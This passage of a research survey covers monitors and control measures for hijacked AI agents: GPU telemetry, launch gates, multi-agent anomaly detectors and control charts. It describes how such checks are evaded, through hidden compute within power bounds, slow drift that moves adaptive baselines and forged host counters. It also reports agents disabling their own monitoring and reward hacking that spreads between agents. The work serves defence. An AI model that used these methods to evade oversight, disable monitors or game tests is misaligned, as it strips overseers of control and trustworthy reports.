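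An answer that arrives too quickly is suspicious, though faster hardware could also explain it. A normal response time proves little, because the provider can wait before sending the answer.

Customers who buy access through a relay, a company that passes requests on to a model provider, face the same difficulty with token counts. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, point out that the relay controls both the counts and the delay. Their test, SWAP, examines the answers instead. It sends the same puzzle twice, once asking for high reasoning effort and once for low, in random order. If the relay secretly gives both requests low effort, each answer is equally likely to be the better one.

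SWAP measures the evidence as if it were betting on the high-effort answer. It starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction f of its current total on each pair. After n pairs, the total is:

W = (1 + f·X₁)(1 + f·X₂) … (1 + f·Xₙ)

Here X is 1 when the high-effort answer is better, −1 when it is worse and 0 for a tie. If the relay is cheating, this is a fair bet, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. SWAP spreads its money over many values of f because the best value isn't known in advance. With an even spread from 0 to 1, seven wins in a row bring the total to about 32. The shortest successful audit in the tests took 14 requests, or seven pairs.

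On a relay set up for the experiment, SWAP certified every honest service and wrongly certified 3.7% of the downgraded ones. Six of seven commercial relays failed at least one audit. A failure doesn't prove cheating, because only 20 of the 27 models tested could be certified at all.

SWAP would not detect a hijacked prompt, because an agent can put full effort into an attacker's task. Its results are relevant to takeover mainly because a hijacker who controls a relay could falsify the same counts and delays.

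A verifier can get more reliable timings by setting the work itself. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes sending a GPU random puzzles and timing the answers on the verifier's clock. If something else is using the GPU, the answers should arrive late. One puzzle is a large matrix multiplication, which uses the same circuits as a language model. Another needs steps that the GPU can't perform in parallel, and a further test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory.

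Some puzzles require searching for a number that satisfies a condition, and the time this takes depends heavily on luck. Even after 100 rounds, the average time for such a puzzle is uncertain by about 10%, so a small hidden workload could go unnoticed. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of usage and do not claim to prove what a GPU is doing.

### What a power meter can rule out

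A power meter outside the server can measure compute use without relying on the server's own counters. But the energy needed for one operation varies widely, so it is hard to convert a power reading into an amount of computing.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used per operation on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format, and the values being multiplied accounted for a factor of nearly two.

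An operator can exploit this range to hide work. Write C for the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low for the most and least energy each might need, and r_hidden for the energy of a hidden operation. Write ΔE for the uncertainty about the energy the server uses when idle. The meter can't exclude hidden work of up to:

hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) · C + ΔE] / r_hidden

Suppose the verifier knows that the declared work uses a 16-bit format, in which an operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The A100 can perform 312 trillion such operations a second. If the declared work uses 42% of that capacity, its power draw is uncertain by about 143 watts. The idle power adds another 41 watts. Hidden operations in an 8-bit format need only 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power about 360 trillion of them every second.

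That is 116% of the GPU's 16-bit capacity, and it would just fit in the remaining time because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. A real operator might not reach this upper bound. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%.

If the verifier can impose further restrictions, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the bound falls to 5.9%. But 5.9% of the A100's 16-bit capacity is still about 18 trillion operations a second. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so the hidden share would be enough to generate about 1,000 tokens a second, although memory speed might lower that rate.

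Power is therefore most useful for detecting large hidden workloads. A hijacked agent that changes one account number barely affects the meter.

### A supervised runtime for computing clusters

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) takes a stricter approach to agents that launch scientific simulations. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the runtime. Its October 2026 version controls a job both when the agent submits it and while it runs.

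A launch gate first reads the agent's command and compares it with the site's policy on programs, processors, running time and accounts. It uses no language model, and the same command and policy always produce the same decision. The gate refuses any launch it can't fully interpret.

Once the job starts, each of its parallel processes needs a lease, which is permission to run for a short time. To renew the lease, the machine sends signed confirmation that its security device has found no tampering. A group of coordinator computers must agree to the renewal, so one compromised coordinator among four can't grant it alone. A supervisor around each process pauses it when the lease expires and ends it if the device reports tampering.

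Metere tested the gate with 16 agents that read planted instructions. The agents attempted 24 of the launches those instructions ordered, and the gate refused them all and allowed all 108 legitimate launches. In 12 more attacks on running jobs, including some with coordinators that worked together, the system stopped safely. Supervision added about three seconds to start-up and did not change the main calculation.

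These results cover forbidden launches and tampering. Metere states that the runtime does not check the input files, the parameters given to an approved program, the files or memory of a running job, or what the agent says about the results. A hijacked agent could therefore run an approved program on altered data and report a false answer.

Rerunning the simulation may not reveal this. As with language models, rounding makes even untampered runs differ slightly, and in some simulations the differences grow. If the attacker has altered a table of material properties, every run that uses the table will be wrong in the same way.

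Metere recommends that sites set the inputs themselves, run the job under an account the agent can't use, recompute results from the program's own output, and independently verify any number that affects a decision. These checks address the kind of takeover that the runtime can't detect, but they require people to do much of the work they might have wanted the agent to do.

### Keeping the monitor out of reach

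An attacker who controls the monitor can make any measurement look normal. Monfared and colleagues warn that a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. AEGIS runs its verifier on a separate machine, but it relies on the kernel and the collector on the agent's machine. An agent that gained control of either could send false evidence with a valid signature.

An agent may weaken monitoring even without an outside attacker. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent's account should therefore not be able to stop the collector, edit the constraint profile or change the alarm rules.

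Separate equipment can keep a record that the agent's machine can't alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to compute hashes of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. This could reveal a transfer missing from the server's logs, but only after it had happened.

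Operators also need a rule for missing reports. If the system only records that a monitor has stopped reporting, an attacker benefits from switching the monitor off. In Metere's runtime, a process that can't renew its lease stops, so blocking the reports also stops the attacker's job. However, a failure among the coordinators can also stop legitimate jobs.

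## Finding the compromised agent in a group

Most of the monitors described so far examine one agent at a time, although AEGIS also looks for data passing between agents. In a group, a monitor can also use the agents' messages to trace how an unwanted influence could have spread, and compare each agent with its peers.

Researchers usually treat the group as a graph, with agents as nodes and message channels as edges. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, so a hijacker who controls it can reach all of them in one round. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, so a hijacker's influence takes longer to spread.

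A hijack may change each agent only slightly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, attacked one of six agents through a tool and compared the run with a clean one. No agent's state differed from normal by more than 3%, but the group's combined state differed by 51.78%. Part of this gap may be due to measuring each change relative to the size of the normal state. If the combined state is a simple average, a gap this large is possible only when the agents' normal states mostly cancel out, leaving a small average.

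### From messages to a score for each agent

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, present a detector that examines the group after each round of conversation:

1. A language encoder turns what each agent has written into a list of numbers, and does the same for the messages along each edge.
2. A graph neural network, a model built for data of this shape, updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that send it messages. Repeating this brings in information from further away.
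3. A classifier turns each agent's final numbers into a probability that an attacker has compromised it.
4. The system cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so the others stop receiving their messages.

Wang and colleagues trained the G-Safeguard detector to pick out attackers, using labelled recordings of conversations in which they had given some agents that role. They trained it on groups of eight and then used it on groups of up to 80. In a group of 65, the share of agents behaving maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds fell from 51% to 12%. But when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes tested. The researchers also acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the detector identifies an attacker.

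A detector trained on known attacks may miss a new kind. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns from normal conversations instead of labelled attacks. According to Shi and colleagues, it combines information about each agent, its neighbours and the whole group. It trains by contrasting normal agents with artificially corrupted versions of them, and scores each agent on how abnormal it looks.

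*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with their peers more directly. Its detector, XG-Guard, averages all the agents' representations to capture what the group is discussing, then measures how far each agent is from that average. It also scores individual words, so an operator can see which phrases raised an agent's score.

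In tests by Pan and colleagues, G-Safeguard had an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, XG-Guard 0.87 to 1.00 and BlindGuard 0.56 to 0.94. They treat G-Safeguard as an upper bound because it had the advantage of labelled attacks. XG-Guard assumes that most agents in a conversation are healthy. If an attacker controls most of the group, the group average reflects the attacker's agents, and the healthy ones look abnormal.

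### Distance from normal hidden states

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) presents AcMAS, which uses each agent's hidden states rather than the graph. Unlike a probe, it measures how far those states are from their average in normal runs.

The operator first runs the group without any attack. For each response, AcMAS takes the hidden state at the last layer and last token, scales it to length 1 and averages the results to get μ. The default is 100 normal runs, though about 50 work nearly as well. For a new hidden state h, the distance from normal is:

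δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between h and μ. The distance δ is 0 when h and μ point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. AcMAS flags an agent when δ exceeds 0.12, an angle of about 28 degrees.

AcMAS doesn't remove the agents it flags. It moves the hidden state towards the average and has the model write its response again:

h_new = h + λ · (μ − h)

λ = (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12)

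AcMAS keeps λ between 0 and 1. At a distance of 0.20, λ is about 0.35, so the hidden state moves roughly a third of the way to the average. At a distance of 0.35 or more, λ is 1, so the average replaces the hidden state completely.

This correction can't supply missing facts. In an example from the paper, an agent's poisoned memory contains the claim that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England, and the corrected group gives the right answer, South Africa. An average of normal hidden states is unlikely to contain Tolkien's birthplace, so the answer presumably came from the model's training or from elsewhere in its context. If an attacker had changed a customer's account number, the model might have no other source for the real one.

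Xu and colleagues compared AcMAS with the graph detectors on five kinds of attack. Agents respond in fixed rounds in synchronous runs, while in asynchronous runs each agent starts when its task is ready.

| Detector | Healthy agents flagged, synchronous | Compromised agents detected, synchronous | Healthy agents flagged, asynchronous | Compromised agents detected, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
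| AcMAS | 4–6% | 93–95% | 5–7% | 92–94% |
| G-Safeguard | 20–26% | 78–82% | 45–50% | 49–55% |
| BlindGuard | 30–35% | 59–63% | 52–56% | 37–42% |

G-Safeguard was barely better than guessing in asynchronous runs, and BlindGuard flagged healthy agents more often than compromised ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to timing. When agents act at different times, some messages are old and others have not arrived, so the graph no longer resembles the complete rounds the detectors were trained on. AcMAS avoids this problem because it checks each agent separately.

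The low false positive rates depend on choosing the threshold and the baseline average well. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using labelled attacks, so AcMAS may do worse on unfamiliar attacks. The average also has to come from tasks similar to those the agents are doing. When they computed it from quiz questions and then gave the agents tool tasks, AcMAS flagged every healthy agent. The false positive rate was still 16% after they added 200 normal runs of the new task, and fell to 7% after 300. They suggest discarding the old average and computing a new one from 50 to 100 runs.

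Hidden states depend strongly on the task, so it is unclear how much of the distance comes from the attack itself. In the paper's example of a memory attack, the compromised agent also has a different system prompt, with instructions to convince the other agents of its answer. AcMAS may be detecting the new prompt as well as the false memory. Healthy agents with equally unusual prompts would make a better comparison, for the same reason that probes need matched negatives.

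Like probes, AcMAS works only on models the operator runs. Xu and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, which would shift the hidden states gradually, and call them an open challenge. They expect such attacks to be difficult because the attacker would have to keep every step below the threshold for a long time. In synchronous runs, AcMAS updates its average after each round using the agents it has not flagged, which a patient attacker may be able to exploit.

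### Four false flags per round

A false positive rate that looks low for one agent can be a nuisance in a group. Suppose 80 healthy agents work together and the detector wrongly flags each with probability 0.05 in each round:

80 × 0.05 = 4

With 80 agents and a 5% false positive rate, the operator can expect about four false flags per round. If the errors are independent, the chance of a round with no false flags is 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. If an attacker has compromised one of the 80 agents and the detector catches it 95% of the time, only about one flag in five will be correct. At G-Safeguard's best false positive rate of 0.20, the operator could expect 16 false flags per round.

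Xu and colleagues report that AcMAS was more than 97% accurate in groups of 8 to 80 agents. An accuracy of 97% allows two or three errors per round in a group of 80. Operators could wait for repeated flags before acting, as manufacturers do with control charts, but a compromised agent could do more harm in the meantime.

### Fixed quotas and quiz questions

Some tests hide this problem by fixing the number of agents the detector flags. Pan and colleagues always label the three highest-scoring agents as attackers, and say they follow BlindGuard in this. The usual test has eight agents, three of them attackers, so a perfect ranking produces no errors.

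The rule always flags three of the eight agents, so it makes errors whenever the number of compromised agents is not three. If one is compromised, it flags at least two of the seven healthy agents, a false positive rate of at least 29%. If none are, it flags three of eight healthy agents, or 38%. If five are compromised, it misses at least two. The detector only ranks the agents and does not decide whether an attack has happened, which is usually what an operator needs to know first.

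Many of the attacks try to spread wrong answers to quiz questions. In one example, the attacker tries to persuade the group that Groundhog Day falls on 15 March. An agent that believes this gives a wrong answer, but it doesn't leak a password or make a payment. G-Safeguard counts both incorrect answers and malicious behaviour as successful attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, 29% of agents answering common-sense questions already counted as successfully attacked in the opening round.

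Comparing an agent with its peers is also easier on quizzes, because uncompromised agents that answer the same question should mostly agree, so an agent arguing for a different answer stands out. In a software team, the planner, programmer and reviewer should write about different things, so a careful reviewer might look like the outlier. AcMAS keeps a separate average for each model but not for each role.

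The tool attacks are closer to real takeovers. In one, an agent searches a user's notes for a budget and finds an instruction to give somebody permanent access to the user's smart lock. AcMAS, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard all had their highest false positive rates on the tool attack set in synchronous runs.

### Checking a message before delivery

The detectors above examine an agent after it has responded, when it may already have called a tool. SAIGuard checks each message before the recipient reads it.

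The method adds the message to a simulated copy of the group and passes it through a small graph network, in which each layer stands for one round of conversation. The tested version has two layers, so it estimates the message's effects up to two steps away. A decoder trained only on clean runs then reconstructs the simulated states. It does this poorly for unfamiliar states, so a large error suggests the message is risky.

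SAIGuard sets its thresholds without using any attacks. For a set of errors from clean runs, with median m, the threshold is:

threshold = m + 3 · 1.4826 · MAD

MAD is the median distance of the errors from m. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the errors follow a normal distribution. In that case, about 0.13% of clean errors would exceed the threshold.

SAIGuard flags a message if the error for any agent, or for the group as a whole, is too large. With eight agents, nine errors could each cause a false alarm. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, about 1.2% of harmless messages would be flagged with eight agents, and about 10% with 80. Real errors won't fit these assumptions exactly, but an operator should recheck the thresholds as the group grows.

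Averaged over four kinds of attack and four network shapes, the attack success rate was 5.4% with SAIGuard, 17.4% with G-Safeguard and 34.6% with no defence. Task accuracy was 89.8% with SAIGuard and 79.5% with G-Safeguard. These tests also used eight agents and three attacks, and most of the tasks were questions with a right answer.

SAIGuard blocks a malicious message from outside the group. If someone has altered a message between two agents, it discards the message and has the sender write it again, which is less disruptive than losing the agent. But if the sender is the hijacked agent, it may write the same thing again.

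### Failures without an attacker

An agent can behave unusually because it has made a mistake. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on ordinary failures, including 376 coding runs and 660 customer-service runs. An adapted version of G-Safeguard, trained on these failures, distinguished failed coding runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.828. This shows that the same kind of graph model can learn to recognise ordinary failure, so an alarm from such a model need not mean that anyone has hijacked an agent. It doesn't show that the original G-Safeguard would mistake ordinary failures for attacks.

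The graph contributed little. In a repeated comparison, the graph model scored 0.824 and a linear model using hand-built features scored 0.819, a difference that could be due to chance. An adapted version of *GUARDIAN*, which models messages as a graph that changes over time, scored 0.767 without labels, and an off-the-shelf outlier detector that ignores the graph scored 0.765. No method scored above 0.665 on the customer-service runs.

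Zhao and colleagues also found shortcuts in the data. Failed coding runs tended to be shorter, so run length predicted failure fairly well. In a separate test for unnecessary permissions, one data source always put the tool the agent needed at the top of the list. A rule that flagged every tool except the first got a perfect score on that source without reading the tool names.

Finding the source of a failure is difficult even for strong language models. Given the record of a failed run, GPT-5.5 identified the decisive mistake 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so between 45% and 50% of the time. An operator who asks a model which agent caused a problem should therefore check the answer before removing an agent.

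### The cost of isolating a suspect

Cutting off an agent stops its messages, but the group also loses the work that agent was doing. Xu and colleagues measured this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information. Five agents had separate roles, such as finding documents, selecting evidence and writing the final answer.

They report that task completion fell from 0.96 to 0.68 with G-Safeguard. The 0.96 is AcMAS's own score under attack, so the comparison is between two defences and doesn't show a fall from normal performance. Completion here means only that the group produced an answer. The share of correct answers includes a run without an attack:

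| Condition | Correct answers on HotPotQA |
|---|---|
| No attack | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 4.4% |
| Attack, G-Safeguard isolates suspects | 35.5% |
| Attack, BlindGuard isolates suspects | 33.2% |
| Attack, AcMAS corrects suspects | 61.9% |

Isolation was much better than doing nothing, but the group still lost over two-fifths of its normal accuracy. Poor detection doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate, because completion was again 0.68 when Xu and colleagues kept AcMAS's detector but isolated the agents it flagged.

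False alarms can disrupt a task even when there is no attack. If a task needs all five agents and the detector wrongly flags each one independently with probability 0.05 per round, at least one healthy agent will be cut off in about 23% of rounds. An attacker might also try to get a healthy agent removed by making it look suspicious. One option is to keep a spare agent for each important role, so that it can take over the task from a clean starting point when the original is cut off.

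Isolation may also leave the hijacker with too much power. G-Safeguard cuts an agent's messages to its peers but doesn't revoke its credentials or tools. A hijacked agent with email access could still send data to a stranger, so an operator who is confident in the alarm should suspend that access as well.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Peers can change an agent's behaviour without hijacking it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to special-case the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it special-cased the faulty test to pass it.

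Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The behaviour also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of other agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

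Detectors that compare agents with their peers can flag the wrong agent when most of the group cheats. If 15 of 16 agents cheat, the honest one is furthest from the average, so a detector that always flags the three agents furthest from the average would almost certainly include it. The group therefore needs a standard that its members can't change, such as a fixed rule against special-casing tests or tests that the agents can't see.

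Whether the spread of cheating through a group counts as a takeover depends on how it began. In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. If other agents copy cheating that began this way, no hijacker is involved. But an attacker could plant the first cheat to get faulty code into a product, and the agents that copied it would be serving the attacker. The copying agents would have the same weights, software and instructions in both cases.

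A detector should raise an alarm either way, because the agents are breaking their deployers' rules, but it should not label all of them as hijacked. A more useful report would list which agents broke the rule, in what order, and what each had read beforehand. An investigator could then look for the first case and check whether someone had planted it.

Isolating every agent that cheated could remove most of the team, so the shared record is a better place to start. Marking a cheat as rejected is not enough. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would work better.

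Early warnings helped more. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record had already accepted it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A system that accepts work only after it passes hidden tests would avoid approving the cheat.

Restarting the affected agents may help too. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. But the new problem came with an empty record, and a restarted agent that reads the old record could start cheating again.

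## Alarm thresholds, gradual change and false positives

A monitor needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The rule has to keep false alarms manageable when takeovers are rare and allow for agents whose normal behaviour changes as they learn.

### A hundred attacks in a million tool outputs

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 tool outputs, and 100 of them carry attacks. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs. That gives 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so under 1% of the alarms are real. Statisticians call this share the precision. With π for the base rate, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate:

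precision = π·t / [π·t + (1 − π)·f]

When attacks are very rare (π is tiny), the false positive rate f matters much more than the detection rate t. Catching every attack would add only five real alarms. Cutting f to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would then be real.

*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found this effect when GPT-4.1 judged whether other models' answers contained hidden manipulation. Precision had already collapsed when 5% of the answers contained it, which is 500 times the base rate in the example.

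An operator would need about 30,000 harmless outputs without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that a detector's false positive rate is as low as 0.01%. The available tests are much smaller. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on tool outputs from two simulated workplaces, replaying the correct tool calls without any model so that every output was certain to be harmless. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of 1,872 outputs. If the outputs are treated as independent, its true rate could still be 0.16%, or 1,600 false alarms per million harmless outputs.

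Prompt Guard 2 was among the best of the fifteen detectors, whose false positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector classified the message "Password updated" as an attack with full confidence. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of the tool outputs in one workplace and 67% in the other. An operator who set ProtectAI v2's threshold using ordinary prose would have greatly underestimated its false positive rate on tool outputs.

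Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set their thresholds to block 1% of one collection of harmless instructions, but those thresholds blocked a different share of other harmless text. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that detectors gave near-certain attack scores to harmless text that used security vocabulary, and that changing the threshold did not remove the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging such text.

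A false alarm rate per output also understates how often tasks are disrupted, because one task involves several outputs. In Liu's tests, the first version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 3.5% of outputs in the AgentDojo workplace, but it flagged at least one output in 12.4% of tasks. Tasks averaged three or four outputs each. If the rate were 1% and errors were independent, an agent that reads 100 outputs during a task would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

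### Two checks with the same blind spots

An operator can send everything the first detector flags to a second one and raise an alarm only if the second flags it too. If the second is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, it would filter out 99% of the 10,000 false alarms, leaving about 100, and keep about 90 of the 95 real ones. Together, the two detectors would have a false positive rate of 0.01% but miss about five more attacks than the first alone.

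Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for two checks that aren't independent. They apply it to attacks that get past both of two safeguards, but it holds for false alarms too. If the checks wrongly flag shares f₁ and f₂ of harmless outputs, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both wrongly flag is:

f₁·f₂ + ρ·√[f₁(1 − f₁)·f₂(1 − f₂)]

The table applies it to the example, with the same correlation for missed attacks.

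| Correlation between errors | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 91 | 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 92 | 3,070 | 3% |
| 1 (identical) | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

Even a weak correlation between two checks removes most of the gain in precision. It also means that an operator who raises an alarm when either check fires will miss more attacks. If each check misses 5% of attacks, 0.25% of attacks get past both when the checks are independent, but 1.7% do when the correlation is 0.3.

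Real checks seem to share errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an open model and tried to jailbreak it into answering harmful requests. Two separate attacks on the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. For attacks on different safeguards, no pair's correlation was clearly distinguishable from 0.62. Much of the overlap arose because some requests get through more easily than others, whatever the defence. The full set of safeguards also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% the researchers had predicted from the safeguards' separate error rates.

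A second check can still be useful. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) compared several prompt-injection detectors example by example and found that their errors were concentrated in the same areas but not identical. However, agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains, if they consistently make the same mistake, there is no contradiction to notice.

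Checks that use different evidence should have fewer errors in common. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two such checks. A probe scans tool outputs for planted instructions, and a separate classifier evaluates the agent's actions using only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic withholds the tool outputs and the agent's explanations from the classifier so that neither can influence its decision. The company hasn't published a correlation between the two checks' errors.

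### Control charts for groups of agents

A gradual takeover may never produce a single output that looks suspicious, so a monitor has to track behaviour over time to detect it. Factories have long done this kind of tracking with control charts, which plot a measurement at regular intervals and raise an alarm when it leaves a normal range. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts the method to groups of agents.

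Their monitor puts the same M questions to every agent at regular intervals and uses a language encoder to turn the answers into numbers. If X_a and X_b are the resulting tables of numbers for two agents, or for one agent at two times, the distance between them is:

D = ‖X_a − X_b‖ / M

The double bars mean the straight-line distance over all the numbers in the tables. The monitor then places a point on a map for every agent at every moment, so that distances between points match D as closely as possible. It compares the set of points at each moment with the sets at other moments and reduces each moment to a single number, S.

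The limits come from a reference period with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The monitor raises an alarm when S falls outside:

μ ± k·σ

With k at 3 and a steady, normally distributed S, about 0.27% of ordinary readings fall outside the limits. An operator who took a reading every minute would get about four false alarms a day. With k at 2, the rate is about 4.6%, or about 65 false alarms a day.

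The reference period matters more than k. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini exchanged answers to 50 questions. Ten of the answers changed from time to time, as the answer to a question about the weather would, and the other 40 stayed the same. Each agent began with its own share of the answers and had to learn the rest from the others.

When the limits were fixed using steps 100 to 300, ordinary learning soon pushed S below the lower limit, and the alarms continued. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps adjusted as the agents changed, and S mostly stayed within them. Stopping the agents from learning would have kept S steady, but agents that didn't update their memories fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions.

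### A takeover slow enough to move the baseline

A baseline that adapts to learning can also adapt to an attacker's gradual changes. Suppose the monitored statistic S drifts upward by 0.005 standard deviations at every step. After 2,000 steps it has moved by 10 standard deviations, far outside a typical fixed limit. But a 200-step moving average lags about 100 steps behind, so the drift puts the latest reading only about half a standard deviation above it.

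Helm and colleagues tested this with one hostile agent. From step 400, it answered a growing share of questions with a planted phrase, up to 75%. When the share reached 75% within 10 steps, S jumped and went outside the limits several times in a row. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved along with S and the chart raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy fell sharply in the fast case, then partly recovered. In the slow case, it declined gradually and settled at a lower level.

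They then ran 100 repetitions each with no attack, a fast attack over 100 steps and a slow attack over 800 steps. Hundreds of runs with a language model would have cost too much, so they used a simple program that looked up stored answers. When it retrieved the planted phrase, it repeated it 80% of the time, about as often as the real model had. The fast attack produced a clear burst of alarms with k at 2, 3 or 5. The slow attack raised fewer alarms at every setting, and with k at 5 its alarm rate was almost the same as with no attack.

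The paper proves two results about moving baselines. A lasting shift raises the alarm rate only while the window still contains readings from before the shift, after which the rate returns to normal. And with enough hostile agents, some gradual schedule can shift the group by any amount up to a certain ceiling while keeping the alarm probability arbitrarily close to the normal false alarm rate. Spreading the same total influence over more windows leaves less in each, so an attack that is harder to detect takes longer.

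The proof assumes that normal readings are independent and always follow the same distribution. Helm and colleagues say this assumption fails both in practice and in their own simulation. They conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss some slow attacker, but they prove nothing about monitors in general.

Larger simulations, again using the simple program instead of a model, had up to 100,000 agents. In one setting, 100 hostile agents among 100,000 got the planted phrase into the memories of 57% of the others, and the chart raised 35% fewer alarms than in matched runs without an attack. But with 50 questions in circulation instead of 500, attacks on groups of at least 1,000 agents raised the alarm rate by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. An agent that holds the phrase in memory does not necessarily obey the attacker, so these figures measure the spread of influence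 rather than complete takeovers.

### Fixed questions, restarts and accumulated evidence

An operator can keep a fixed baseline for behaviour that should never change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) does this for a related problem, where a company uses one model to grade another and needs to know which has changed. The grader regularly rescores a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Changes in the other model can't affect those answers, so any shift in their scores must come from the grader. The method detected a silent change of the grader's version in all 60 runs, and correctly attributed a change to the grader's prompt in 110 of 120.

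In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, 40 of the 50 questions had permanent answers. A fixed accuracy threshold for those 40 might have exposed the slow attack without penalising learning, though the researchers didn't try it. An attacker can evade such a threshold by leaving those answers alone. Li's experiments used a grader that had changed but was not concealing the change.

Periodic restarts limit how long an attacker's influence can build up. Security researchers study them with a game called FlipIt, in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of something like a computer or a password. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) explains that neither player knows who is in control until they make a move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) gives reinstalling the software as an example of a defender's move.

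If an operator restarts an instance every day and an attacker regains control once a week at a random moment, the attacker holds the instance for half a day a week on average, or 7% of the time. If the operator restarts weekly and the attacker returns daily, that share rises to 93%. According to *QFlip* (2019), the game's inventors proved which strategies do best against certain fixed schedules, but left open how to design adaptive strategies in general. All of this is theory about ordinary computers, and it assumes that a restart removes the attacker completely.

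Restarts and checks should also come at unpredictable times, since an attacker who knows the schedule can behave well during each check or return just after each restart. The best evidence is the experiment by Baser and colleagues, where random checks on a model's layers caught most of the attacks designed to avoid them, while predictable checks caught none. Varying the checks can invalidate ordinary statistical tests, which assume a plan made in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses tests whose false alarm rate stays within a set limit however the auditor picks the next question or decides when to stop.

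Such tests can accumulate weak evidence. After each step, the monitor calculates how much more likely the readings so far would be under a takeover than in normal operation:

M = P(readings | takeover) / P(readings | normal)

The monitor raises an alarm when M, the running product of the factors by which each step favours takeover, reaches 1/α. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes this rule, which guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm during a run is at most α. If α is 1%, the threshold is 100. If each step favours takeover by a factor of only 1.2, M passes 100 at the 26th step, even though no single step would justify an alarm.

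Repeating an ordinary test after every new observation does not guarantee a limit on false alarms. When Li did this, the test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Another common detector, Page–Hinkley, stayed within its false alarm limit after careful calibration but detected a real change in the grader only 8% of the time.

The guarantee applies to each run separately, so false alarms still add up over many runs. The monitor also needs a baseline of normal readings. *E-valuator* (2025) applies such tests to agents' action sequences and builds its baseline from runs labelled as successful or failed, so its evidence concerns failure rather than takeover. If the agents legitimately learn, old examples stop describing normal behaviour, and the moving-baseline dilemma returns.

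Nobody seems to have tested any of these responses against a slow takeover of working AI agents. Among the 116 papers in the survey, Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks spread over several sessions, so researchers have no common way to measure progress.

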